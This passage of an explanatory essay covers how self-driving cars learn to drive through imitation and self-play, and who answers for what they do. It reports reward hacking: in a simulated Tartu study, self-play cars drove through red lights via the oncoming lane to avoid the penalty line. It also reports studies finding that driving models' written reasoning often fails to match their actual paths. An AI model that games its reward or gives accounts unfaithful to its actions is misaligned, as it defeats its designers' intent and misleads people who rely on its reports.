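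Simulations can reveal some of these effects if they include several copies of the software. According to *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), most simulations instead put one automated car among vehicles that follow a script. Cheng and colleagues looked for deadlocks, in which cars wait for each other indefinitely. For example, a car going straight on and a car turning left across its path might each stop to let the other go first.

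Their program records which car is waiting for which and looks for a closed loop. It also adjusts routes and starting times so that the cars reach the same spot at the same time. In tests on two research driving systems, it produced about 188 deadlocks, compared with about 59 for the best alternative method. Deliberate searching therefore works, but these numbers don't measure how often commercial cars deadlock. Waymo's cars have had at least one similar standoff. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two had apparently hit each other, and the third had stopped nearby.

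Developers may have other priorities. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) had five practitioners at Volvo Cars rate 12 open questions about testing. How much testing is enough for "multi-agent driving" scored 2.8 out of 5, tied for the lowest rating. Even a good deadlock test would have missed the queue in December, though, because the cars were competing for remote staff as well as road space. To catch the problem, a test would have had to simulate the staff too. Alternatively, a planner at Waymo could have compared the number of cars in the city with the number of staff available to respond to them.

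Human drivers respond to a dark traffic light in different ways. One waits too long, another goes out of turn and a third doesn't notice the light. Some of these errors are more dangerous than a stationary Waymo, but they rarely all happen together, and none of the drivers needs an answer from the same 70 people. At a four-way stop, two polite drivers may both wait, but one will soon lose patience or wave the other through. Developers can keep cars from waiting for each other by giving each a slightly different random delay, as some computer networks do when two machines transmit at once. They can also train the software among copies of itself.

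Variety among agents doesn't prevent every shared failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also proves that agents running entirely different models can still face a shared risk if they respond to each other more strongly in some conditions than in others. In San Francisco, human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock.

### Whether the fleet is an agent

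Each car in the car park was an agent in the minimal sense, since it detected a vehicle backing towards it and honked to avoid a collision. But the honking served no common goal, and nothing suggests that the cars' software represented the noise or the neighbours.

The individual honks come fairly close to unintended goal-directed conduct. The car correctly detected something reversing towards it, and it pursued safety in a way Waymo rejected. But the horn was useless because the other vehicle was also a Waymo, which the car's software apparently didn't register. The cars waiting at dark signals are easier to classify because they did what Waymo had designed them to do. Nobody chose the resulting gridlock, but it happened without any car going beyond its design.

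The cars in both events affected each other, so it would be slightly misleading to call either event just the sum of many identical responses. One car's reversing made the next one reverse, and one car's request lengthened another's wait. But interaction alone doesn't make a group an agent, since human drivers produce traffic jams in much the same way and a jam has no goals.

Waymo's whole operation, including its staff and dispatch software, is a better candidate for an agent. It keeps track of the cars, and it can suspend the service or send them back to their depots in waves. It can also now mark a blackout, so one decision can change how every car in a region drives. But people at Waymo designed this system and can intervene in it, so calling it an agent doesn't move responsibility away from them. Waymo knew how many cars it had sent out and how many people it had to help them, while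 the number of other cars in the queue was of no use to a car waiting at a dark signal.

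## Driving learned from data and self-play

Many newer cars learned much of their driving by copying people or practising in simulation, while a training program adjusted a network's internal settings, often millions of them. An engineer may therefore never have specified how much room a car leaves beside a parked van. How far the developers' choices determine the car's conduct depends on how the training works.

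### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, a network trains on recordings that pair each situation with what a human driver did in it. The network assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts it so that the human's actual choice gets as high a probability as possible. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a simple version of this objective. Training minimises

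loss = sum over all recorded moments of −log p(human's action, given the situation)

If the network assigns the human's action a probability of 90 percent, that moment adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with 2.3 if the probability is 10 percent.

Collisions, traffic laws and the destination don't appear in this formula, so the network copies bad habits as readily as good ones. Suppose one in ten recorded drivers rolled through a certain kind of stop sign, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest. The loss is lowest when the network assigns a 10 percent probability to rolling through. The developer then has to choose how the car selects an action. If it always takes the most probable one, it will stop every time, but if it picks at random according to the probabilities, it will roll through one time in ten.

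Small errors can also build on each other. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A car that drifts slightly gets a view a little unlike anything in its data, makes a slightly worse decision, and drifts further. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second and one in 1,000 is bad. If the car recovered from each error at once, it would average 0.6 bad decisions in a minute of driving, compared with about 149 if the first error made every later decision bad.

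*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, found that copying 30 million examples of recorded driving was not enough for a network to handle complex driving. The researchers deliberately disturbed some of the recorded driving. They also had to specify some of what they wanted, by adding penalties for undesirable events and an incentive to make progress. The resulting network drove a real car.

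### Learning the wrong cause

A network can also copy an action without learning the reason for it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking well from the light alone, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard hidden would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead, and would drive better despite having less information.

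De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that shows the same pattern. One network received an overhead image and the car's recent path, while another received only the image. The network given the path predicted recorded driving better, but when the two networks drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely. The path probably gave it a shortcut, because what a driver has just done is usually a good guide to what they do next.

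To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then compared subsets by letting the network act or by asking an expert. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and notes that each instance has needed either its own fix or the more burdensome step of consulting an expert during training. In one well-known instance, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

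Such a car would look timid or stubborn to the driver behind. Its behavior is also hard to classify. The software in the Cruise crash represented the scene incorrectly, whereas the network in the brake-light example may well represent it correctly, including the pedestrian, but has learned the wrong connection between the scene and braking. This is still a plain failure rather than unintended goal-directed conduct, because hitting the pedestrian serves no goal the car has.

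### Practising against copies of itself

Reinforcement learning can work without recordings of human driving. In self-play, many copies of one network drive among each other in a simulator, and each improves as the others do. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues did this with a simulator called Gigaflow (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. They estimated the cost at less than $5 per million km, which would put the full run under $8,000.

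The simulator ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on one of eight maps. The same network controlled cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and it trained without any recordings of human driving. The researchers tested the network on three standard benchmarks, two of which use recorded real-world traffic, and it beat the best earlier systems on all three, including systems that specialised in one of them. On the Waymo-based benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five.

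Several skills appeared that nobody had scripted:

- When an accident blocked all the other lanes of a road, the cars learned to merge into the one that remained. After 5 billion training steps, cars from the farthest lane still usually failed, and after 100 billion all of them got through.
- A car whose route was blocked 156 metres ahead turned off early, although the software had no separate planning module.
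- A car that needed to turn round made a three-point turn if the oncoming driver stopped, and otherwise drove round the block.
- A car with an accelerating tailgater behind it moved briefly into the oncoming lane to let the tailgater pass.

In a long test among copies of itself, with weights that put safety first, the network averaged over three million km between incidents. This figure isn't comparable with human crash rates, because the surrounding road users were equally careful and the network received their positions and speeds directly, without having to recognise them on camera. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended the method to camera images and adapted it to real-world observations.

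The network learned how to drive without human data, but the researchers still defined good driving through its reward function. The function had nine parts, including rewards for reaching waypoints and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort, reversing and crossing a stop line on red.

### One network, several driving styles

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each simulated driver its own randomly chosen weights for these rewards. A driver with a low penalty for collisions took more risks, and one with a low penalty for running red lights was more likely to run them. For each driver, the network received that driver's weights as an input but not those of the drivers nearby, so it had to learn to drive among them without information about their priorities. A designer can change the driving style by entering different weights, without retraining the network.

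The incentives can interact with other settings in ways a designer has to work out. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so arriving sooner is worth more. Suppose reaching the destination is worth 1 point, the discount is 1 percent per second, and waiting at a red light takes t seconds. Running the light pays whenever

penalty < 1 − 0.99ᵗ

The right-hand side is about 0.10 for a ten-second light and 0.45 for a one-minute light. With a penalty of 0.2, the car should wait at the short light and run the long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues foresaw this and limited red lights in training to ten seconds, so that drivers with a high red-light penalty never had a reason to run one. In the benchmarks, the network also waited at much longer lights, which the researchers think happened because it reacts to the present situation.

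The weights give developers only coarse control over driving. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with penalties on a scale from 0 to 1. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no further difference. A car with a high collision penalty also has limited ability to avoid crashes with cars that have a low one. In 49 percent of collisions, one of the cars had a collision penalty below 0.1, although only about a fifth of pairs chosen at random would include such a car.

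### What the rewards left open

Sisask and colleagues' networks, which were about a tenth of the size of Apple's and had much less practice, drove worse. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that touched it. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to use that lane to drive around it and enter the junction on red without a penalty. This accounted for 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others arose because the researchers' rule differed from the benchmark's on cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

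The detour is a clear case of unintended goal-directed conduct. The network received the light's correct colour and made progress in a way its designers reject. The detour was also a correct response to a flawed formula, in the sense that Knox and colleagues insist on. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself on red. But Apple's network very rarely ran red lights with a penalty they believe was similar to their original one, so the flaw in the formula doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

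The cars also learned priorities that had little to do with traffic law. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a yield line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of them. Hiding the line changed the outcome of only one encounter. Each car could predict the other well enough to avoid a crash, but a human driver on the main road would have expected to go first.

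Cornelisse and colleagues call such habits "alien" conventions. They trained one network by pure self-play, rewarding it only for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. They trained another the same way, but penalized it for departing from what an imitation network trained on 30 minutes of human driving would do. They then tested each among replayed recordings of human traffic. The network with the added penalty caused collisions in 0.7 percent of trials, compared with 2.1 percent for pure self-play and 1.6 percent for an imitation system trained on 52 days of human driving.

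Both self-play networks completed about 97 percent of trials successfully, but they drove quite differently. The network trained by pure self-play drove fast and left narrow gaps, averaging 3.8 seconds per trial. The one that also used human data averaged 6.4 seconds, kept longer gaps and gave way more. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute much of the rush to discounting, which makes earlier arrival more rewarding, whereas people aim to arrive on time but seldom as fast as possible. The replayed drivers could not react to the car, so the tests are only a rough guide to how it would interact with real drivers.

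### Trained networks on the road

Commercial developers mix these methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts train together, as in an end-to-end system. But the model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text and which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, this part can prompt the car to turn round.

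Waymo trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, where another network, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The Critic also flags poor driving by the fleet on real roads. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data and tests the retrained software before release. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, so its cars increasingly learn from the driving of other Waymos.

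A separate validation layer checks every path the driving network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop", but it uses AI and isn't just a list of written rules. It can enforce a rule only if the software detects that the rule applies. Two months after Waymo published this description, its cars were driving into closed freeway lanes again. Either the layer didn't detect the closures or it accepted the paths anyway.

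Tesla and Wayve rely more on a single trained network. Tesla adopted one for city driving in version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, and removed most of the hand-written code for that task. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models "still hallucinate" and a car can't start over after an error. Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument. A human supervisor is the main external check on privately owned Teslas and on the prototypes Wayve showed with Stellantis, but Tesla's driverless taxis have no such supervisor.

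Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", and then generate a path. Many of the contributors listed in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) could have changed such a manoeuvre through their work, although none of them wrote it directly. Different people selected the driving data, led the human labelling, improved the automatic labelling, built the software that grades the reasoning, and ran the tests on vehicles.

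### Whether written reasoning explains the action

A model's written reasoning can help investigators after a crash only if it reflects what produced the car's path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that reasoning can be unfaithful because some models produce both the text and the path from the same visual information, without the path depending on the text.

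Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by rewriting the models' own text to state a different decision, keeping the camera images the same, and measuring how far the car's path moved. They subtracted the effect of rewording that didn't change the decision, then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the path went to the side stated in the original text.

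| Model | Effect of stating a different decision (blank cameras = 100%) | Effect of deleting the text | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA, a research model, usually drove the way its text described, but the text seemed to have only a weak influence on the driving, since changing what it described had less effect than deleting it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning of its text, but its statements of "left" or "right" predicted its direction no better than chance. The edits to its text may have changed its speed more than its direction. Across all the scenes, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by one centimetre. A bend in the road could put a car that moved slightly left on the right by the end of its path, but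 this should not erase the difference entirely.

When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the images, such as the truck a model had cited, the new reasoning never mentioned it, but the path didn't always follow the revised reasoning. Foutter and colleagues found a similarly loose link between reasoning and path in 200 Alpamayo examples, where further training by reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

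They then trained a model with rewards for reasoning that fits the scene and is consistent with the action. Consistency improved by 4 and 18 percent over two other training methods. As they point out, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a model could write a consistent account while computing the path some other way. So after a crash, an investigator should treat the written reason as a hypothesis. Rerunning the software with the supposed cause removed would give much better evidence of what caused the action.

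### Waymo at pedestrian crossings

In December 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo's cars often wouldn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He filmed more than a dozen failing to yield within a week, according to Ionescu's (2024) summary in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, the road has a 35 mph limit, and cars failed to stop even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

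Human drivers do this too, and the cars may have learned it from them. Waymo (2023) wrote that it gathered insights from human drivers and used machine learning to make its driving "smooth and human-like". The cars could also learn it indirectly. A predictor trained on traffic in which pedestrians wait because drivers don't stop will forecast that the next pedestrian will wait too. The planner can then treat the way as clear, even if it has never copied a driver who failed to yield.

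This behavior can also arise without imitation, however. Sisask and colleagues' network had never trained on human driving, and it stopped for waiting pedestrians in only 39 percent of 64 crosswalk tests. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15 percent of cases. Its rewards encouraged it to avoid hitting pedestrians and to keep moving, but not to let pedestrians go first. Waymo's recordings of manual driving also came from what it calls high-quality driving, so they presumably contained fewer bad habits than ordinary traffic does.

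Waymo's reply to Fowler, reported in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, suggests another source. The company said its cars consider signs of whether a pedestrian means to cross, such as forward motion, and might not stop if cars beside them don't yield. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. Philip Koopman agreed that the cars should stop and suggested they could do so conspicuously.

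One safety argument for considering the next lane is that a pedestrian who walks in front of a stopped Waymo may be hit by a car passing it. But a car that doesn't stop leaves the pedestrian on the median, and an obvious stop may persuade other drivers to yield. A car can also slow down early enough to stop if the pedestrian steps out.

The evidence that Waymo's cars learned this habit from people is weak, because Fowler's videos can't show which of these causes was responsible and one crosswalk is a small sample. Bindley's article of a year later describes other resemblances to human drivers, including a passenger's complaint that the cars, like Uber drivers, sometimes wait across the street from the address, but a rule about where to stop could just as easily explain that. The origin of the crosswalk behaviour also matters less because Waymo defended it as a judgement about intent. If the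 cars did pick up the habit in training, the company knew about it by the end of 2024 and had a policy that permitted it.

### The controls developers keep

Developers of a learned system can't edit a manoeuvre directly, but they have other ways to change it.

| Control | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Remove recordings of rolling stops, or add rare road closures | Good recordings can still teach the wrong cause |
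| Setting the rewards | Make red lights or crashes cost more | The network may find a gap in the formula, and a higher penalty may change nothing |
| Further training | Correct a fault that appeared on the road | It may alter driving that was already good |
| Checking each path | Block a path that breaks a limit | The check depends on recognising the situation, and a blocked car still needs somewhere safe to go |
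| Testing before release | Keep a faulty version off the road | Tests cover only the situations that testers included |

Changing how a network is trained can have side effects. When Cornelisse and colleagues added 30 minutes of human driving to their network's training, it caused two-thirds fewer collisions, but in the same tests the share of trials in which it left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. A developer who measured only collisions would have missed the increase in road departures.

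Release tests are supposed to catch such trade-offs. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria and a governance process that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates. Two months after publishing it, Waymo released the predictor that led some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Even sensible criteria can miss a fault like this one, which appears only when a car has already yielded to a bus.

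These controls work best together. If a network learns to bypass a red light by driving in the oncoming lane, a path check can block the detour while the developer corrects the reward. But if the check and the network rely on the same mistaken classification of a closed lane, both will probably fail at the same time.

### Designed, or only bounded by design

There is a good case that learned driving is still designed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked out that an impatient network would run long red lights, and changed the simulated lights to prevent it. Sisask and colleagues identified the gap in the stop line that some of their cars exploited. On this view, a training run is an indirect way to write a program, and bad results are bugs whose cause the developer hasn't found yet.

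The encounters on the side roads in Tartu are harder to fit into this account. The designers wanted the car on the main road to go first, but no reward favoured either car, and training settled which car went first in some other way. The designers had ruled out crashing but left open both acceptable and unacceptable ways to avoid it. Calling the result "designed" would extend the word to anything a designer failed to exclude. It would also suggest that an engineer could have predicted the result from the rewards, when the researchers had to run 63 encounters to find it.

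So "bounded by design" better describes a learned habit when it first appears, and such a habit leaves more room for agency beyond the developers' intentions than the rules in Uber's or Cruise's cars did. But a developer can watch what the network does before and after releasing it. Once a company has seen a habit and could train it out or block it, releasing the car with that habit is a choice, much like leaving a default setting unchanged. Sisask and colleagues listed the red-light detour as an obstacle to using their network in real traffic. If they put it on the road in Tartu without fixing this, they would have chosen to accept a detour that nobody programmed.

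## Whether developers answer for what the car does: the philosophical dispute

Suppose a developer released a car that had learned the red-light detour, and the car hit a cyclist crossing on green. The developer would have helped cause the crash by training the car. The cyclist could reasonably expect the developer to explain what happened and help put it right. But whether anyone at the company deserved blame would depend on what they knew or should have known about the detour, and what they could have done about it.

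Philosophers use the word "responsible" for causing a harm, being accountable for it and being blameworthy for it, which explains much of their disagreement. Being accountable means owing others an explanation and some effort at repair, while being blameworthy requires some fault, such as recklessness. A developer can cause a harm without being accountable for it, and can be accountable without being blameworthy. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that the three usually coincide for human drivers. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian has caused the injury, deserves blame and has to pay compensation. When a machine does the driving, the developer may meet only some of these conditions.

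### Control and foresight

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
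2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so its makers and operators can't predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what it does there.
4. Nobody else has enough control either, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to that building. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its makers must allow them.

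Commercial cars fit this description less well than the lift does. Waymo says it retrains its software centrally and tests the result before release, so its cars don't change their own rules while driving. Its engineers can't predict every manoeuvre, but they can study a fixed version of the software before anyone rides in a car running it.

A bigger problem is how much control the argument requires for responsibility. Matthias himself says that if a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. The manufacturer can't predict which candle will explode, but it controls how it makes candles and whether it sells them. A car developer likewise can't predict at which junction its car will go wrong, but it controls the training, the tests, the operational design domain and the release.

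Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. He also dismisses statistics about how often lifts fail, because they can't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. For a car developer, disclosure and failure rates are most of the question of responsibility. Cruise couldn't predict where the next collision like the one in San Francisco would happen, but it did estimate how often one might, and a company with such an estimate can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

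Part of Matthias's argument still holds. If a developer has tested its car thoroughly and restricted it sensibly, and the car still does something that no reasonable test would have revealed, blaming the developer would be unfair. So a developer can sometimes be excused for not foreseeing what its car would do, but only if it made a serious effort to foresee it.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

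Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be tried for it. He rules out the programmers unless they were negligent, because blaming them for a machine that learns from experience would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent the aircraft accepted a risk, as with artillery that may miss, but Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. He also argues that punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

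This argument doesn't transfer easily to cars. Sparrow discusses future machines with something like desires and values of their own, and he compares existing autonomous weapons to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A car driving to an address that somebody typed in is much more like the existing weapons. His premise about just war also has no obvious counterpart on the road, where people accept that some deaths are nobody's fault, as when a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack.

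Sparrow also argues that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to whoever deploys it. That argument might help a company that sells cars to private owners, though pedestrians haven't agreed to any such transfer. It can't excuse a robotaxi company such as Waymo, which both develops the driving software and decides where to deploy the cars.

Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues, in reply to Sparrow, that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Companies have hierarchies too. At Waymo, for example, a Safety Board decides on recalls, so it is possible to identify who is responsible for at least some decisions.

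Danaher is concerned with a different gap, which he calls the retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. He cites experiments suggesting that people naturally want punishment to match the offender's guilt. As robots cause more harm, people will look for a culprit. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have been neither reckless nor grossly negligent. Insurance, or liability without fault, can compensate the victims but can't satisfy the wish to punish. Danaher warns that this could lead people to pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

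Danaher accepts that a wish to punish doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment. His claim about large teams is more doubtful. He argues that when blame is spread over many programmers, each bears too little to match the harm, since none of them controls the finished robot. But one person's blame need not shrink because others share it. If an engineer and a manager both know that a car runs red lights and both approve its release, each may be as blameworthy as if they had acted alone.

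Each person is less to blame when everyone knows only a small part of the problem, as may have happened with Uber's weakened safeguards. The remedy is for a developer to give somebody the job of understanding the whole system and the authority to stop its release.

Danaher considers a stronger version of this, in which senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. He worries that it could discourage useful inventions and would be hard to apply to loose networks of developers. He also recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the victors executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Under a fair rule, managers' responsibility would therefore have to depend on what they knew and what they should have found out.

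### The car as a junior partner

Nyholm thinks the gap argument gives the machine too much independence. His own argument starts from the supervised and deferential agency he attributes to cars:

1. A car pursues goals that people set for it, and people supervise how it does so.
2. An agent that acts on other people's initiative and under their supervision is collaborating with them, even if it does most of the work.
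3. If only the supervising partners can understand and answer criticism, they are the ones responsible.
4. So people are responsible for what the car does, and what remains is to work out which people.

Nyholm supports this with examples about children. A child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting on its own initiative, but a child raking leaves because a parent asked is collaborating with the parent. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and the child carries the gun, the adult is responsible.

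Nyholm's argument is a good reason to hold people accountable for a car's conduct, but blaming them requires a further argument. The adult in the robbery example wanted the bank robbed, whereas presumably nobody at Waymo wanted a car to drive past children getting off a bus. A closer comparison is a child who tears up the neighbour's seedlings while raking leaves. The parent should apologise and replace the seedlings, but is at fault only if they should have explained the task better or watched more closely.

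Nyholm's two main cases are the 2016 collisions of a Tesla and a Google test car. Tesla held its customer responsible, whereas Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". Nyholm finds both attitudes reasonable, because the person in the Tesla was supposed to supervise the driving, while Google's engineers monitored their car and revised its software. The cases differ less than this suggests, since Tesla also promised to improve its sensors. Both companies were supervising their cars over time, by watching and updating them.

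Nyholm proposes five questions for finding the people most responsible. They give quite different results for a privately owned Tesla and a Waymo taxi.

| Nyholm's question | Tesla with Full Self-Driving on | Driverless Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the car? | The owner on the road, and Tesla through updates | Waymo |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The owner | Mainly Waymo |
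| Whose preferences does its driving style follow? | The owner's choice among profiles that Tesla defined | Waymo's |
| Who is best placed to observe its driving? | The owner on one trip, Tesla across many | Waymo |
| Who broadly understands how it works? | Mainly Tesla | Waymo |

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter. He allows that a real gap could open if people lost control of a machine altogether.

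### Several partners, and the power to update

The philosopher Roos de Jong replied that these questions can point to different people, and that finding everyone involved doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility. Suppose a car crashes on the way to a grocery shop. The owner chose the destination, and the company's software determined how to get there. Each was collaborating with the car, but they weren't collaborating with each other, so they shared no chain of command. Several groups may also have written parts of the software. De Jong concludes that gaps in responsibility can remain even when everyone involved is known.

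Nyholm raises the same case but does not resolve it. De Jong is right that this is a serious difficulty for the Tesla in the table. With Fred Lambert's speeding ticket, for example, it is hard to say how much Lambert contributed by not braking and how much Tesla contributed by removing his speed cap. But the difficulty of dividing responsibility between two parties is a poor reason to conclude that neither is responsible.

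The objection is weaker for a robotaxi company, because the passenger does little more than give an address. De Jong's problem then arises within the company, where outsiders may be unable to tell which manager or engineer made the decision. They can still hold the company accountable while they find out.

Nyholm emphasizes people's power to stop or update the car. This power matters, but it isn't enough for blame. A city's engineers can change the timing of every traffic light, yet nobody blames them for every crash at a junction. They would deserve blame if they knew that one light was causing crashes and did nothing, or if they never checked. Similarly, developers are to blame for failing to correct a car only if they knew or should have known about the fault, had time to act, and had no good enough reason to wait.

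Waymo could update its cars throughout the school bus episode. Before its engineers understood the fault, the company could be blamed only for earlier choices, such as whether it tested the new predictor around stopped buses. Once they knew the cause, it needed a much better justification for keeping the cars running during school hours.

Blame can't depend entirely on the power to update the cars either. If it did, a company could avoid blame by selling cars it couldn't correct, which would be worse for everyone else on the road.

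### Blaming the nearest person, or charging every user

Tesla's claim that the owner is in control is a good defense only if the owner can really supervise the car. Otherwise, the owner becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

If the video was poor, the term may fit the remote assistant on East Oltorf Street better than it fits the Tempe operator, because other people had designed the ambiguous prompt and the procedure. A developer that gives a person the final say should check that the person has the information, time and controls to use it. Otherwise, adding the person gives the public somebody to blame without making the car much safer.

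Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin want all users of self-driving cars to share responsibility for crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. As Nyholm summarises their argument, holding manufacturers responsible could discourage them from developing cars that would save lives. Users can't be responsible for failing to intervene, because crashes will be too rare for anyone to stay alert. Blaming only the users whose cars crash would punish them for bad luck, since all users take the same risk.

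This is a sensible way to pay victims, but it could weaken the developer's reason to improve the car. Suppose a million users pay for $50 million of harm a year, or $50 each, and the developer could halve the harm by spending $10 million. The improvement is worth making because it prevents $25 million of harm, but the users get the savings while the developer pays for it. The fund could correct this by charging developers according to their cars' crash records. Even then, it would not settle who was at fault, and Nyholm suspects that many people would still want somebody to punish.

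The argument about luck also works only if all users impose the same risk. An owner who selects Mad Max probably imposes more risk than one who selects Sloth, and robotaxi passengers have no control over the software.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that responsibility gaps exist. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm can be traced to people, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand somebody to blame, and there is still no gap.

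The second half of Tigard's argument usefully corrects the assumption that every death must have a culprit. But the argument doesn't show which half applies to a particular crash, and a developer could easily misuse it. A company that kept poor records would make responsibility harder to trace, and could then say that nobody was to blame. A developer can use Tigard's argument as a defence only if someone has honestly tried to trace the decisions.

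*Find the Gap* (2024) adds that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of what they do, but still hold each other responsible. The paper defends this practice partly because it helps make people more responsible in future. On this view, criticising a developer for an understandable oversight can still be worthwhile, because the developer learns what others expect of it. This seems right for criticism, though it would be a poor justification for severe punishment.

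Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are several responsibility gaps and that learning machines are only one cause. A large bureaucracy can produce the same gaps without any learning software.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone involved in an avoidable crash has a legitimate excuse |
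| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to others | Engineers can't explain why their network chose a path |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions | A regulator permits a car on the basis of technical evidence that citizens can't examine |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | A prediction team improves average accuracy and assumes that another team is checking school buses |

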